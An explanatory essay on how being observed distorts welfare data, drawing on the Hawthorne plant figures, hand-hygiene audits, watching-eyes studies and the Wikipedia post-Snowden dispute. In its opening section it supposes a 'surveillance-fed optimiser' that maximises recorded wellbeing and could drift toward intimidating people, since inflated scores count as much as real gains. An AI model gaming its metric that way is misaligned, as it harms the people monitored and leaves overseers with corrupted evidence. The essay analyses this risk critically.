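# How being watched distorts the evidence about people's welfare

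## What counts as welfare data, and how can watching people spoil it?

Welfare data is any record that someone uses to judge people's wellbeing, such as a survey answer, a search history or a national unemployment figure. Governments, companies and researchers rely on these records because nobody can directly observe how well another person's life is going. People often know they are being recorded, which can change what they do, what they say, and whether they appear in the data at all. Reactivity is the general term for changes in behaviour or answers caused by observation or measurement.

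Reactivity is mostly a technical nuisance in medical trials. It matters more when whoever keeps the records also makes decisions about the people in them, such as who gets help and who gets a visit from the police. The extreme case is a surveillance-fed optimiser, a system that learns about people from monitoring data and acts on them to raise some measure of their wellbeing. It would depend on welfare data for everything it did, but would also give people strong reasons to tamper with that data.

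### Three kinds of record

Self-reports are what people say about their own lives. The usual example is a single question, "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Stray (2020) notes in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* that the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions, and that the question is about equally reliable across cultures.

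Behavioural traces are what people leave behind while doing something else, such as searching, shopping or carrying a phone. One group of economists used the frequency of Google searches for positive terms about work, health and family to predict about 76% of the daily variation in life satisfaction in the United States. Bellet and Frijters (2019), in *Big Data and Well-being*, a review of such methods, report this result and add that the approach would not easily transfer to another period or language.

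Official indicators are statistics that an institution compiles, such as the homicide rate. The Better Life Index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes that rate along with life expectancy and long-term unemployment. It also includes self-reports of life satisfaction and of whether people feel safe walking alone at night. A composite index like this has the weaknesses of every measure it includes.

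### Proposals to read wellbeing at scale, and to raise it

In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard proposes that happy humans reinforce machines' behaviour positively and unhappy humans negatively. He writes that a human being can know about 200 others well, while machines will be able to know billions.

Large datasets are poor predictors of an individual's happiness, according to Bellet and Frijters (2019). Ordinary survey information, such as income, family and health, explains no more than about 15% of the variation in life satisfaction between individuals. The pages a person had "liked" on Facebook explained 2.8%, and the wording of status updates explained between 2% and 9%. Averages over whole populations are much easier to predict, as the Google result suggests.

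They also looked forward to reading emotions at a distance. Software could by then recognise around 80% of the emotions on human faces in video, and they suggested using it on groups of schoolchildren, prisoners and train passengers, without identifying anybody. Part of their reason was that people have an incentive to "game" surveys once wellbeing becomes a policy tool. Gaming means changing what goes into the record to get a better decision, without changing the condition the record is meant to show. Yet they concede in the same chapter that individuals can fake a smile or practise a gait if they have a reason to. Random mistakes do cancel out in a group average, as they say, but the average would still be distorted if every prisoner on a wing put on a smile for the camera.

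According to Stray's reconstruction, Facebook told its product teams around the start of 2018 to pursue "meaningful social interactions" in the name of users' wellbeing. The company surveyed a panel of thousands about what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and ranked those posts higher. Facebook estimated that related changes to its video recommendations cut time on the site by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the new goal had a real effect. Stray found no public evaluation of whether anyone's wellbeing had improved.

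The most fully documented case is smaller. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2023) describe it in *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they ran a system called My Wellness Check at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They modelled it on a thermostat, with a survey as the sensor. Students, counsellors and deans met in workshops to read the responses and propose actions, some of which the university carried out. For example, it paid for ergonomic chairs and desks after the responses showed that home working conditions predicted wellbeing. The team counted 20,311 participations over two years and eight survey rounds. Students' average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 in June 2020 to 5.3 in March 2021, then rose to 6.1 that November, when the university could return to business as usual.

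People did most of the processing in this loop, and the designers chose not to track individuals. They acknowledged that nobody had evaluated the actions statistically, so they could not say whether the system had caused the recovery. In the last round, only 1,492 of 27,270 students completed the survey, about one in eighteen, and the scores don't show how the rest were doing. As evidence that the survey was a good sensor, the team reported that its questions together explained 75% of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 51% and 42% for two established questionnaires. But the answers to those questions and the life satisfaction ratings came from the same students in the same sitting. If some of them wanted to look well and others did not, this difference would affect all their answers and could even improve the fit.

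Van der Maden's later dissertation, *Designing Positive AI* (2024), lists seven challenges for AI that serves wellbeing. Reactivity arises in two of them: getting people to express how they feel, and turning what they express into a metric.

### Four ways a record goes wrong

People may really act differently while someone is watching. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, count pedometers among the best evidence for this reactivity, because people who wear one walk more, particularly if they can read the step count. The wearers did take the recorded steps, but the error comes when someone uses the watched week to infer what unwatched weeks are like.

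People may also report falsely, as when an unhappy man answers 8, which changes the record but not his welfare. False reports can be hard to distinguish from real changes. In randomised studies that French and colleagues cite, people who filled in a questionnaire about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not. The questions may have made them worry, or made them readier to admit a worry they already had, and the scores would look the same either way. Facebook posts are similarly hard to interpret. Negative emotion in them is associated with low life satisfaction, but positive emotion is not associated with high life satisfaction. Bellet and Frijters take this as a hint that unhappy people feel pressure to seem happier. That is plausible, though routine birthday greetings could produce the same pattern.

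People may also drop out of the data. Suppose five people in a group of ten have a true welfare of 8 and five have 4, so the average is 6. If three of the unhappy ones stop answering, the average rises to almost 6.9, even though every answer is honest. Such dropout can reverse a finding. Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents*, compared people by how many calls interviewers for an American consumer survey had needed to reach them. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach. The study doesn't link this to fear of surveillance, but it shows how much can depend on who is missing. Bellet and Frijters's remark that people everywhere are willing to answer questions about their wellbeing may therefore hold only for those who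 pick up the phone.

Finally, an intermediary may alter the record without any action by the people it describes. For example, a police officer might record an assault as a lesser offence, or a school might leave a pupil's absences out of its return. Restaurants may also manipulate the online ratings that are supposed to show how much customers enjoyed their meals.

### When a distortion matters

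A simple equation helps to keep these apart:

recorded welfare = true welfare + response to being watched + noise

Noise means accidents, such as a bad night's sleep or a slip of the finger, that push the record up as often as down. The middle term includes false reports, altered records and changes in behaviour that leave the person's life no better or worse. A change in behaviour that improves the person's life belongs in the first term. There is no equation for people who drop out, and their absence distorts only the averages.

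Averaging more data reduces random error. The Delft students' answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the average of 100 randomly chosen students would typically be off by about 0.2 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.02. More data does not reduce the error caused by being watched, because that error is in the same direction each time.

Whether it does harm depends on how it varies. Take two invented towns, Aldham and Brayford, and ignore the noise.

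| Case | Place and year | True welfare | Response | Recorded welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response everywhere | Aldham | 6.0 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| | Brayford | 7.0 | +0.5 | 7.5 |
| More fear in Aldham | Aldham | 6.0 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| | Brayford | 7.0 | +0.2 | 7.2 |
| Fear grows over time | Aldham, last year | 6.0 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| | Aldham, this year | 5.6 | +1.5 | 7.1 |

If people in both towns inflate their answers by half a point, Brayford still leads by 1.0. If people in Aldham are more afraid and inflate their answers by over a point more than people in Brayford do, Aldham scores higher even though life there is worse. And if fear in Aldham grows from one year to the next and adds a full point to the inflation, a real decline of 0.4 is recorded as an improvement of 0.6. A comparison reverses whenever the difference in inflation runs against the true difference and is larger than it.

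French and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials. Reactivity alone does not bias the comparison between a treated group and a control group, but it does when, for example, researchers measure one group more than the other. They add that the bias is often small enough to ignore. But even a constant response distorts decisions that depend on an absolute level. If help goes to towns that score below 6.2, Aldham loses it because its score is inflated to 6.5. A response also cannot stay constant near the end of a scale, since a person at 9.8 has no room to add half a point.

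### Which way people bend the record

People pretend to be content where they would be punished for discontent, and they exaggerate their need where help goes to the needy. Both motives can be present in one clinic. French and colleagues observe that patients assessed by their regular doctors or nurses may want to appear to need help in order to obtain services, or to appear competent in order to keep a good working relationship.

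The two tendencies can cancel out in an average and still misdirect money. Suppose two groups both have a true welfare of 5, but one fears the authorities and records 6, while the other hopes for a grant and records 4. The overall average is still 5, which is correct, but all the money goes to the second group.

An outsider can therefore find it hard to guess even whether a measurement is too high or too low. Stray gives the example of recorded polarisation, a different kind of measure, which could fall because a community has grown more tolerant or because its minorities have stopped speaking up.

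### The claim about power

For a system that maximises recorded welfare, a point added by people's response to being watched counts as much as a point added by a real improvement in their welfare. If intimidating people is easier than improving their lives, the system may drift towards intimidation without anyone having intended it. This suggests that a surveillance-fed optimiser's evidence gets worse as its influence over people grows, in the sense that the record does less to reduce uncertainty about their true condition. In the limit, everybody records an 8 whatever their life is like, and the data are useless however many there are.

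The claim depends on a chain of links, each of which could fail.

1. People know or suspect that the system is watching, and that its conclusions matter to them. Those who have no idea of it have nothing to react to.
2. They react, and they go on reacting. Habituation, the fading of reactivity as people get used to observation, might confine the damage to the first few weeks.
3. The reaction grows with the stakes, meaning how much a person gains or loses by what the observer concludes. Campbell's law, which holds that an indicator becomes more corrupt the more people use it for social decisions, is the best-known version of this link. The small biases of clinical trials are weak evidence against it, since most participants have little to lose by an answer.
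4. The reaction varies between people or over time, and the system cannot work out the variation and subtract it. An observer with some independent source of evidence might manage to.
5. Nothing in the design separates the record from its consequences for the person who supplied it. My Wellness Check went some way towards such a separation by making its data anonymous and acting on the university as a whole.

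## Do people behave differently when they know they are watched, and does it wear off?

People do behave differently when they know they are being watched, and the difference can be large. This is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where workers supposedly produced more whatever the experimenters did, because someone was paying attention to them. That story is mostly wrong, and the better evidence comes from elsewhere. The clearest is from hospitals, where electronic sensors keep recording behavior after the observer has left.

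### The Hawthorne factory

Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant varied the lighting in three departments where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded their output. Textbooks later reported that output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the rooms again. Nobody had formally analysed the figures, and most experts thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston.

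The figures don't fit the textbook account. The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when nobody was working, and output rose sharply on the following Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same, because output was always low on Saturdays. After allowing for the weather, holidays, defective parts and other influences, Levitt and List found no statistically significant response to a lighting change on the day or the day after.

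A slower effect is harder to rule out. In the first year, output climbed to about 10% above its starting level while the experiments ran, then fell when they paused for the summer. That looks like a response to attention, but the summer falls were probably seasonal. In the second year, the engineers experimented in only one room, where output peaked at about 20% above the starting level. Output also rose substantially in the other two rooms, and it fell in all three the following summer.

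In one statistical model, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, even after adjusting for the general upward trend. The difference disappeared once the comparison allowed for month-to-month variation, so output did not jump when the experiments started or drop when they stopped. Levitt and List leave open whether the experiments raised output gradually or something else was improving in the one room where the experiments continued.

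Levitt and List also tested whether the workers were responding to the engineers, who the workers knew controlled the lamps but not the sun. If they were, they should have responded more to artificial light than to daylight. They did, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. Levitt and List call this weak evidence, which seems fair, so estimating how much observation changes people requires other studies.

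### What an average of many studies can show

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all of them in health research. In some, people only answered questions about their own behaviour, while in others they were watched or told that they were in a study. Twelve of the 19 produced at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect.

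The reviewers could pool the results where the outcome was a yes or no, such as whether someone voted, and they found an odds ratio of 1.17. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, and the ratio divides the odds in the observed group by the odds in the unobserved one. If half of the unobserved people voted, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% of the observed people did. The ratio was 1.21 for the eight studies in which people were observed or knew they were being studied, and 1.11 for five studies in which they filled in questionnaires about their health behaviour.

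These effects are small, but McCambridge and his co-reviewers warned readers not to rely on the averages, because the studies differed so much in what people did and who was watching. They doubted that there is a single Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) later proposed replacing that name with the broader term in their paper's title, *Research participation effects*.

The review also separates two explanations that have different implications for how long the effect lasts. The standard one is that people guess what the observer hopes to see and conform to it, in which case the change should end when the observer leaves. The other is that questions make people think about something for the first time. A patient who answers a questionnaire about cancer screening may decide to go for a test, and she has no reason to change her mind when the researcher leaves.

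Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues became interested in whether being studied changes people's behaviour after running a trial of their own (*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, 2022). The trial tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms would persuade more people to have a flu vaccination. Uptake rose in practices both with and without the posters, while public health data showed a fall. They suspected that the trial itself had changed behaviour. If so, its figures overstated vaccination uptake in ordinary practices.

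### Hand-washing in hospitals

Many hospitals send auditors onto the wards to count how often staff clean their hands when required. Some also have dispensers that record every use, so researchers can compare how often staff use them with and without an auditor present.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months, along with the auditors' movements. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for each dispenser out of sight at the same moments. The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so the increase was not just a result of auditors arriving at busy times. It occurred in the hallways, where staff could see the auditor, with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

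*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* shows how much human auditors and sensors differed when they covered the same rooms in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In one phase, the auditors recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 56% of the occasions that called for it, and the sensors recorded 51%. In the next phase, the figures were 65% and 71%. When the sensors ran around the clock without an auditor, they recorded 40%. Some of that drop could reflect night shifts, but it is much larger than the difference between the auditors' and sensors' figures, so differences in counting probably don't explain all of it.

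The most revealing of these studies, *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used human observers instead of sensors. In a large Taiwanese hospital, 38 people, mostly nurses, observed staff openly, and 93 others, mostly medical students, did so secretly. The students went about their normal duties and memorised short codes for what they saw until they could write them down. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of occasions when observed openly and 55% when observed secretly. The matched-pair odds ratio was 3.2, far higher than the 1.21 from the pooled studies.

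| Group | Open observer | Secret observer | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

A manager who saw only the open audits would conclude that nurses clean their hands far more reliably than physicians, and would probably send the physicians for training. But the secret observers saw almost no difference, with physicians slightly ahead. The ranking reverses here as it did in the invented towns of Aldham and Brayford.

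Groups that already do well have less room to improve, which might explain some of the variation. The gap between intensive care staff and outpatient clinics is a good deal smaller when measured by the share of lapses eliminated under open observation, which was about 37% in intensive care and 53% in the clinics. The gap between nurses and physicians doesn't shrink on this measure, because both started from almost the same level. Open observation eliminated about two thirds of the nurses' lapses and a quarter of the physicians'.

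The choice of observers may have contributed. The open observers were mostly nurses, so nurses were often watched by their own colleagues. Physicians on a ward round had medical students around them whether or not an open observer was there, and some may already have been setting an example. If so, the secret figure for physicians would not show how they behave unobserved. The study can't separate these possibilities, which a hospital would need to do to correct its audits. Subtracting the average gap of 24 points from everyone's figure would still leave nurses well ahead of physicians.

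### Pictures of eyes

The evidence is mixed on whether people care so much about their reputations that even a drawing of eyes on a wall makes them behave better. Some early experiments seemed to confirm this, and British police forces and anti-litter campaigns put eyes on buses, posters and trees. Later experiments often failed to find the effect.

Pictures of eyes and similar cues had no significant effect on generosity in two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and three colleagues, which she summarized for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Most of the experiments asked people to give to charity or to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The first analysis covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants. The second covered whether they gave anything at all, in 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Individual studies had reported effects only in men,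 only with few people nearby, or only with many people nearby. Other researchers had rarely replicated these conditional effects, but the meta-analyses did not test them, so one or two might still prove real.

In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, Dear, Dutton and Fox expected a clearer effect on bad behaviour than on generosity, because generosity does not always improve a reputation. In one set of experiments, people thought a fictional man was warmer if he paid the suggested donation for a charity concert than if he paid less, but paying more than the suggested amount did not make him seem any warmer. Littering or cheating is more reliably embarrassing. Their meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants found that watching eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%.

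The argument is plausible, although they made it after the generosity findings were already in doubt. Fifteen experiments on behaviours as different as littering and lying are also weak evidence for a general figure. They compare their 35% with a 16% reduction in crime from security cameras, but the gap probably arises because the comparison mixes minor misbehaviour with serious crime. It would be strange if a poster deterred people more than a working camera does.

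Neither review included the best-known field experiment, which placed pictures of eyes above an honesty box for coffee. Dear and his co-authors excluded it because nobody had recorded how much each person paid, so they could not tell whether people were being more generous or cheating less. Daniel Nettle, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment, complained in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) that the generosity meta-analysis had left out such field studies by design. He accepts that the effect may be fragile and short-lived in laboratory money games, but says he and his colleagues might have stumbled on circumstances in which it is real.

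Whoever is right, a picture can't report anyone, so even if people learn to ignore one, they may not ignore a camera whose footage reaches their employer.

### A change that people did not notice

A small experiment with real cameras tested whether being watched affects how quickly people become aware of faces, which they can't easily control. *Is surveillance changing how we see the world?* (Barratt, 2025) describes the experiment, which Kiley Seymour and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 54 undergraduates and showed 30 of them the cameras in the booth where they would sit and the live feed in the next room. The other 24 worked in a booth without cameras. Everyone then looked for faces on a screen and pressed a button to show which side each face was on. The researchers showed the faces to one eye and moving, coloured patterns to the other, which delays people's awareness of the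 faces.

The students on camera noticed the faces almost a second sooner and were more accurate. It made no difference whether a face was looking at them. They had no such advantage with neutral patterns, so they weren't simply trying harder at everything.

Seymour interprets this as an overactive survival mechanism. According to Scientific American's *How Being Watched Changes How You Think*, she believes constant surveillance may be putting everyone more on edge. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the students' anxiety did not change over the session, and one session can't show what months of surveillance would do. Most of the students without cameras also said they felt watched, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

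The students on camera said that the camera had not affected their performance, but it had. So an observer can't find out whether people have stopped reacting to a camera just by asking them, because they may honestly report that they have forgotten about it while it still affects what they do.

### Does it wear off?

People who change their behavior when they are watched may go back to normal after the observer leaves or while the observer is still there. Only the second is habituation, and only habituation would help a system that monitors people continuously.

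Hospital staff go back to normal soon after the auditor leaves. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues recorded more than 365,000 uses of hand-hygiene dispensers on two transplant wards. In the room nearest the auditor, staff cleaned their hands about two and a half times as often as usual, and the increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) found that staff in a German intensive care unit cleaned their hands 2.56 times per patient between seven and eight in the morning when a student was observing them, compared with 1.37 times in the same rooms on other days. The rate dropped back as soon as the student left.

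Rahe and his co-authors reduce the student's figure of 70% compliance by 24%, which gives an estimated true figure of 53%. However, their own averages for the whole observation period were 3.9 cleanings per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, a fall of a third. Reducing the student's figure by a third would put true compliance closer to 47%. Even with sensors in every room, it is hard to say how much to subtract.

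There is much less evidence that staff get used to auditors. The Taiwanese hospital had run routine open audits since 2009, and the gap between open and secret observation was still 24 points in 2012 and 2013. The German unit had also had years of audits and training. Wu's team mention letting staff get used to observers as one proposed remedy, but add that there is no standard way to do it.

Staff may even get better at reacting to auditors. For *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, researchers interviewed hospital staff about these audits. An infection-control worker described a nurse who, when she saw the auditors arrive, would go to the team doing its rounds and tell everyone to wash their hands. Some hospitals recruited students as auditors because staff wouldn't recognise them. This worked for about a month, but staff eventually learned whom to look out for, and the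 audits then measured how well staff warned each other.

But auditors come and go, so each visit is a new reminder of being watched. Someone who lives with a camera in the kitchen has no such reminder, so we shouldn't assume that she reacts like a nurse who sees an auditor. One finding about the pictures of eyes weakly suggests that the effect of being watched wears off. Sparks and Barclay, in a study that Northover lists, found that the pictures made people more generous only when they appeared briefly. If that result holds up, people soon learn to disregard a false sign of being watched. It would make sense for them to disregard a real observer too, as long as nothing ever happened as a result.

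The effects of being asked questions can last longer. In McCambridge and colleagues' review, only two studies showed effects beyond six months, one of them about smoking among adolescents. In both, researchers had assessed people repeatedly and relied on self-reports for the outcome, so the questions may have permanently changed the behaviour, or people may have learned how to answer. The same doubt applies to the anxiety questionnaires that French and colleagues described, and would apply to any system that asks people about their mood every day.

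Hand-washing returned to normal within an hour, while some self-reports stayed different for over six months. These findings fit the review's two explanations, though only loosely, because so few studies followed people for long. One explanation is that people conform to an observer's wishes while the observer is present. The other is that a question can make people think about something, and they can keep thinking about it afterwards.

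### Does it matter whether the observer is a machine?

In the hospital studies, the dispensers and sensors were recording all along. Staff in the German unit had six months to get used to the new dispensers and had received feedback on how much disinfectant they used, so they presumably knew that someone was counting. They still cleaned their hands far more often when a student was in the room.

This suggests that people react less to a machine than to a person. But the dispensers recorded which room someone was in and not who it was, so nurses had little to fear from the counts. A sensor that identified individuals and sent their scores to a supervisor might have had a different effect. The German study can't show whether staff had become used to the dispensers or had never cared about them.

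*Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis with a similar result, in which people reported changing their behaviour for video cameras, but less often than for human observers. But people can only report reactions they notice, and Seymour's students did not notice theirs. Cameras may well affect people less than human observers do, or their effects may be harder to notice.

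One reason to expect a difference comes from Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo. Scientific American reports that she and her colleagues found similar effects with pictures of mouths pointing at people, and even with cones. She concludes that the effects come from being the object of someone's attention, which she calls "mind contact". If she is right, a recording should have little effect unless somebody will look at it. The live feed in Seymour's experiment led to a room where a person could be sitting, so it tested the effect of a human observer at a distance. It did not test how people behave in front of software alone.

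When software watches people, other people are usually watching too. De Masi and his co-authors wrote a position paper about AI systems that record children's emergency treatment to document procedures and assess the team's performance. They did not measure any effect of these systems, but they worry that doctors and nurses then have two audiences, the family in front of them and the institution recording them. They cite research on video reviews of trauma care in which recording influenced decisions and made staff hold back emotion, and a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording consultations because they feared lawsuits.

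They therefore worry that the recordings could mislead a model trained on them. If clinicians hide their feelings or avoid an unusual but sensible treatment because of the camera, the model will learn to treat their on-camera behavior as normal practice. The worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown and may depend on who controls the footage. They also describe projects in which staff used recordings to reflect on their own work, which is a different experience from having a manager review the recordings.

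### Why experiments may understate the effect

Participants in most of these experiments had very little at stake; a student who was slow to notice a face, for example, lost nothing. The effects were larger in the hospitals, where colleagues were watching and some compliance rates became public. But the tasks were also very different, so this comparison doesn't prove that higher stakes caused the larger effects.

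Rahe's intensive care unit provides a closer comparison. The student recorded 70% compliance there, whereas a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded between 80% and 85% over the years. Staff may have tried harder for someone whose opinion counted. The student may also have been stricter, or practice may have changed since the specialist's visits. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if staff try harder when more is at stake, and neither observer could do much more than embarrass them.

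Ethics rules prevent researchers from threatening to take away a volunteer's job, benefits or children to see how well he hides his feelings. Volunteers are probably also less sensitive to observation than other people, because someone who hates the idea of a camera at home can decline to join a study of home cameras. Prisoners can't refuse to be watched, and employees often can't either. The people with the strongest reasons to react may therefore be missing from the experiments but present in the data that governments and companies collect.

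Higher stakes also make more elaborate reactions worthwhile. Hand-washing takes a few seconds, and the nurses who warned their colleagues only had to walk a short way. Someone who might lose custody of a child has reason to study what the observer looks for and rehearse it. Habituation could also be weaker when the stakes are high, because a camera is much harder to forget once a neighbour has lost her benefits over what it recorded.

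Keeping up an act is tiring, so there must be some limit to how long people can do it. But constant observation could also change people's behavior permanently, and whether that makes the evidence misleading depends on what the observer is measuring. If an auditor were always present in every hospital room and staff washed their hands properly as a result, the record would be accurate and patients would be safer. Welfare is different, because what people do in front of a camera is only a sign of how they feel. If a care home resident smiled at the camera all day, the record of smiling would be accurate, but the resident could still be as lonely as before.

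## What disappears from the data when people feel watched?

People who feel watched sometimes give up legal activities, such as reading about a subject, voicing an unpopular opinion or visiting a clinic. This chilling effect is a harder problem for welfare data than nurses washing their hands for the auditor, because those nurses stayed in the record. Someone who decides not to search for help leaves no record, and the people most likely to make that decision may be the ones in trouble.

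The best-known large-scale evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by about a quarter that month, though more than half of the fall may have had causes other than fear. There is much less evidence about the searches and conversations in which people reveal that they are unhappy.

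### How silence raises the average

Suppose a town has 800 contented adults with a true welfare of 7 and 200 distressed adults with a true welfare of 3. The council surveys everyone each year, and 60% of both groups answer. Then a rumour spreads that the council passes the answers to officials who can take children into care. The response rate stays at 60% among the contented adults but falls to 20% among the distressed.

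| | Contented people | Distressed people | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the town | 800 | 200 | 6.2 |
| Answers before the rumour | 480 | 120 | 6.2 |
| Answers after the rumour | 480 | 40 | 6.7 |

The recorded average rises by half a point, although nobody's life has changed. If the distressed people's welfare fell from 3 to 2 at the same time, the true average would drop to 6.0, but the recorded average would still rise, to 6.6. The council would also hear from a third as many distressed people as before, and might cut the counselling service they need.

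The size of the error follows from a standard formula:

error in the average = covariance of response and welfare ÷ average response rate

Response means each person's chance of answering. The covariance is zero if happy and unhappy people are equally likely to answer, and positive if happy people are more likely to. In the town it is 0.256, and dividing that by the new response rate of 52% gives an error of 0.49. A low response rate does not bias the average by itself. If the rumour had cut everyone's response to 20%, the average would have stayed at 6.2. Here the overall rate falls only from 60% to 52%, which the council might not think worth investigating.

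To work out the covariance, the council would need to know how the people who didn't answer are doing, which the survey was meant to find out. The usual remedy is weighting, which gives more influence to answers from groups that respond less. Suppose half the adults are young, and so are 150 of the 200 distressed people. Fewer young people answered, so the council gives their answers more weight. This only moves the average from 6.69 to 6.68, because most of the young people who answered are contented and the weighting mainly gives contented people more influence.

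Another option is to assume nothing about the 480 of the 1,000 adults who didn't answer. Their welfare could be anything from 0 to 10, so the true average for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.3, a range too wide to be useful.

When someone gives a false answer, researchers at least know who gave it and can ask again in private. Surveys that follow the same people for years also let researchers see when someone who answered last year doesn't answer this year. Missing data is harder to measure in search logs, because a survey has a response rate, but nobody knows how many searches people considered and decided not to make.

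### Wikipedia after Snowden

To measure how much reading didn't happen, a researcher must estimate how much there would otherwise have been. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, based this estimate on earlier traffic. He matched the words that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under "terrorism" when it monitors social media to 48 articles on the English Wikipedia, including "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

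His model fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

monthly views = starting level + a × months elapsed + b × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + c × months since the disclosures + random error

Here *a* is the earlier trend, *b* is the sudden jump or drop when the news broke, and *c* is the change in trend afterwards. A brief scare would show up mainly in *b*, while a lasting one would hold views down or make them keep falling.

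Across all 48 articles, views immediately dropped by over 30%, with no significant change in trend. But views of the article on Hamas spiked enormously during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Penney also looked at the 30 articles most likely to worry readers and at several groups of articles that shouldn't worry them.

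| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | −24% | Rising before, falling after |
| 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | −26% | Rising before, falling after |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No significant change |
| 26 most popular | No significant change | No significant change |
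| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Still rising |

The last row matters most because it means something unrelated to terrorism was reducing traffic that month. Penney subtracts the 15% and attributes the remaining 10% or so to the disclosures.

Articles on domestic security are the closest comparison, but the results for them are less clear. Traffic to these articles, which cover subjects such as the Department of Homeland Security, fell by 19%. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant, but his results table gives a p-value of 0.010, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. When he corrects for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next month's, the drop shrinks to 7% and becomes insignificant, while the drop for terrorism articles stays at 25%. Traffic to the terrorism articles therefore fell by either 7 or 18 percentage points more than traffic to the domestic security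 articles, depending on the model. Some readers may also have been afraid to look up the security agencies, in which case this comparison would understate the effect.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also notes that the article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This gradual shift could explain a downward trend better than a sudden drop, and it should have affected the comparison articles as well. The total for English Wikipedia kept rising, but it included phones, so its rise is weak evidence that the lasting decline in views of terrorism articles came from fear.

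People had little reason to fear prison for reading an encyclopedia. Penney favours the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's explanation that people worry about embarrassment or about officials labelling them deviant. If this explanation is right, people can censor themselves even when an observer hasn't threatened anyone.

### Was it Snowden or the Boston bombing?

Penney's study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. The Department of Justice hired a statistician to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argued that the fall in views began too early for Snowden's disclosures to have caused it. Thirty-five of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. Excluding the article on Hamas, total views of the other 47 peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing.

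Salzberg mainly objects that the model allows for a break only in June. If traffic rises for a year and then falls, a line that breaks anywhere near the peak will seem to fit. When he moved the break to May, before Snowden's disclosures, the results appeared to show a reversal in May instead. He adds that the comparison articles were on different trends from the terrorism articles before the disclosures, with views of infrastructure articles already falling, so they can't show how views of the terrorism articles would have changed otherwise.

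His objection about the model's 95% confidence band is weaker. He says that about 95% of the monthly totals should lie inside the band, and that only half do. But a band of this kind normally shows how uncertain the trend line is, so plenty of individual months can lie outside it without anything being wrong.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) replied that he had never predicted a peak in May, only a change in level and trend in June. He also objected to Salzberg's choice of four articles, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, because few people would worry about being caught reading them. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, did rise until June and then drop.

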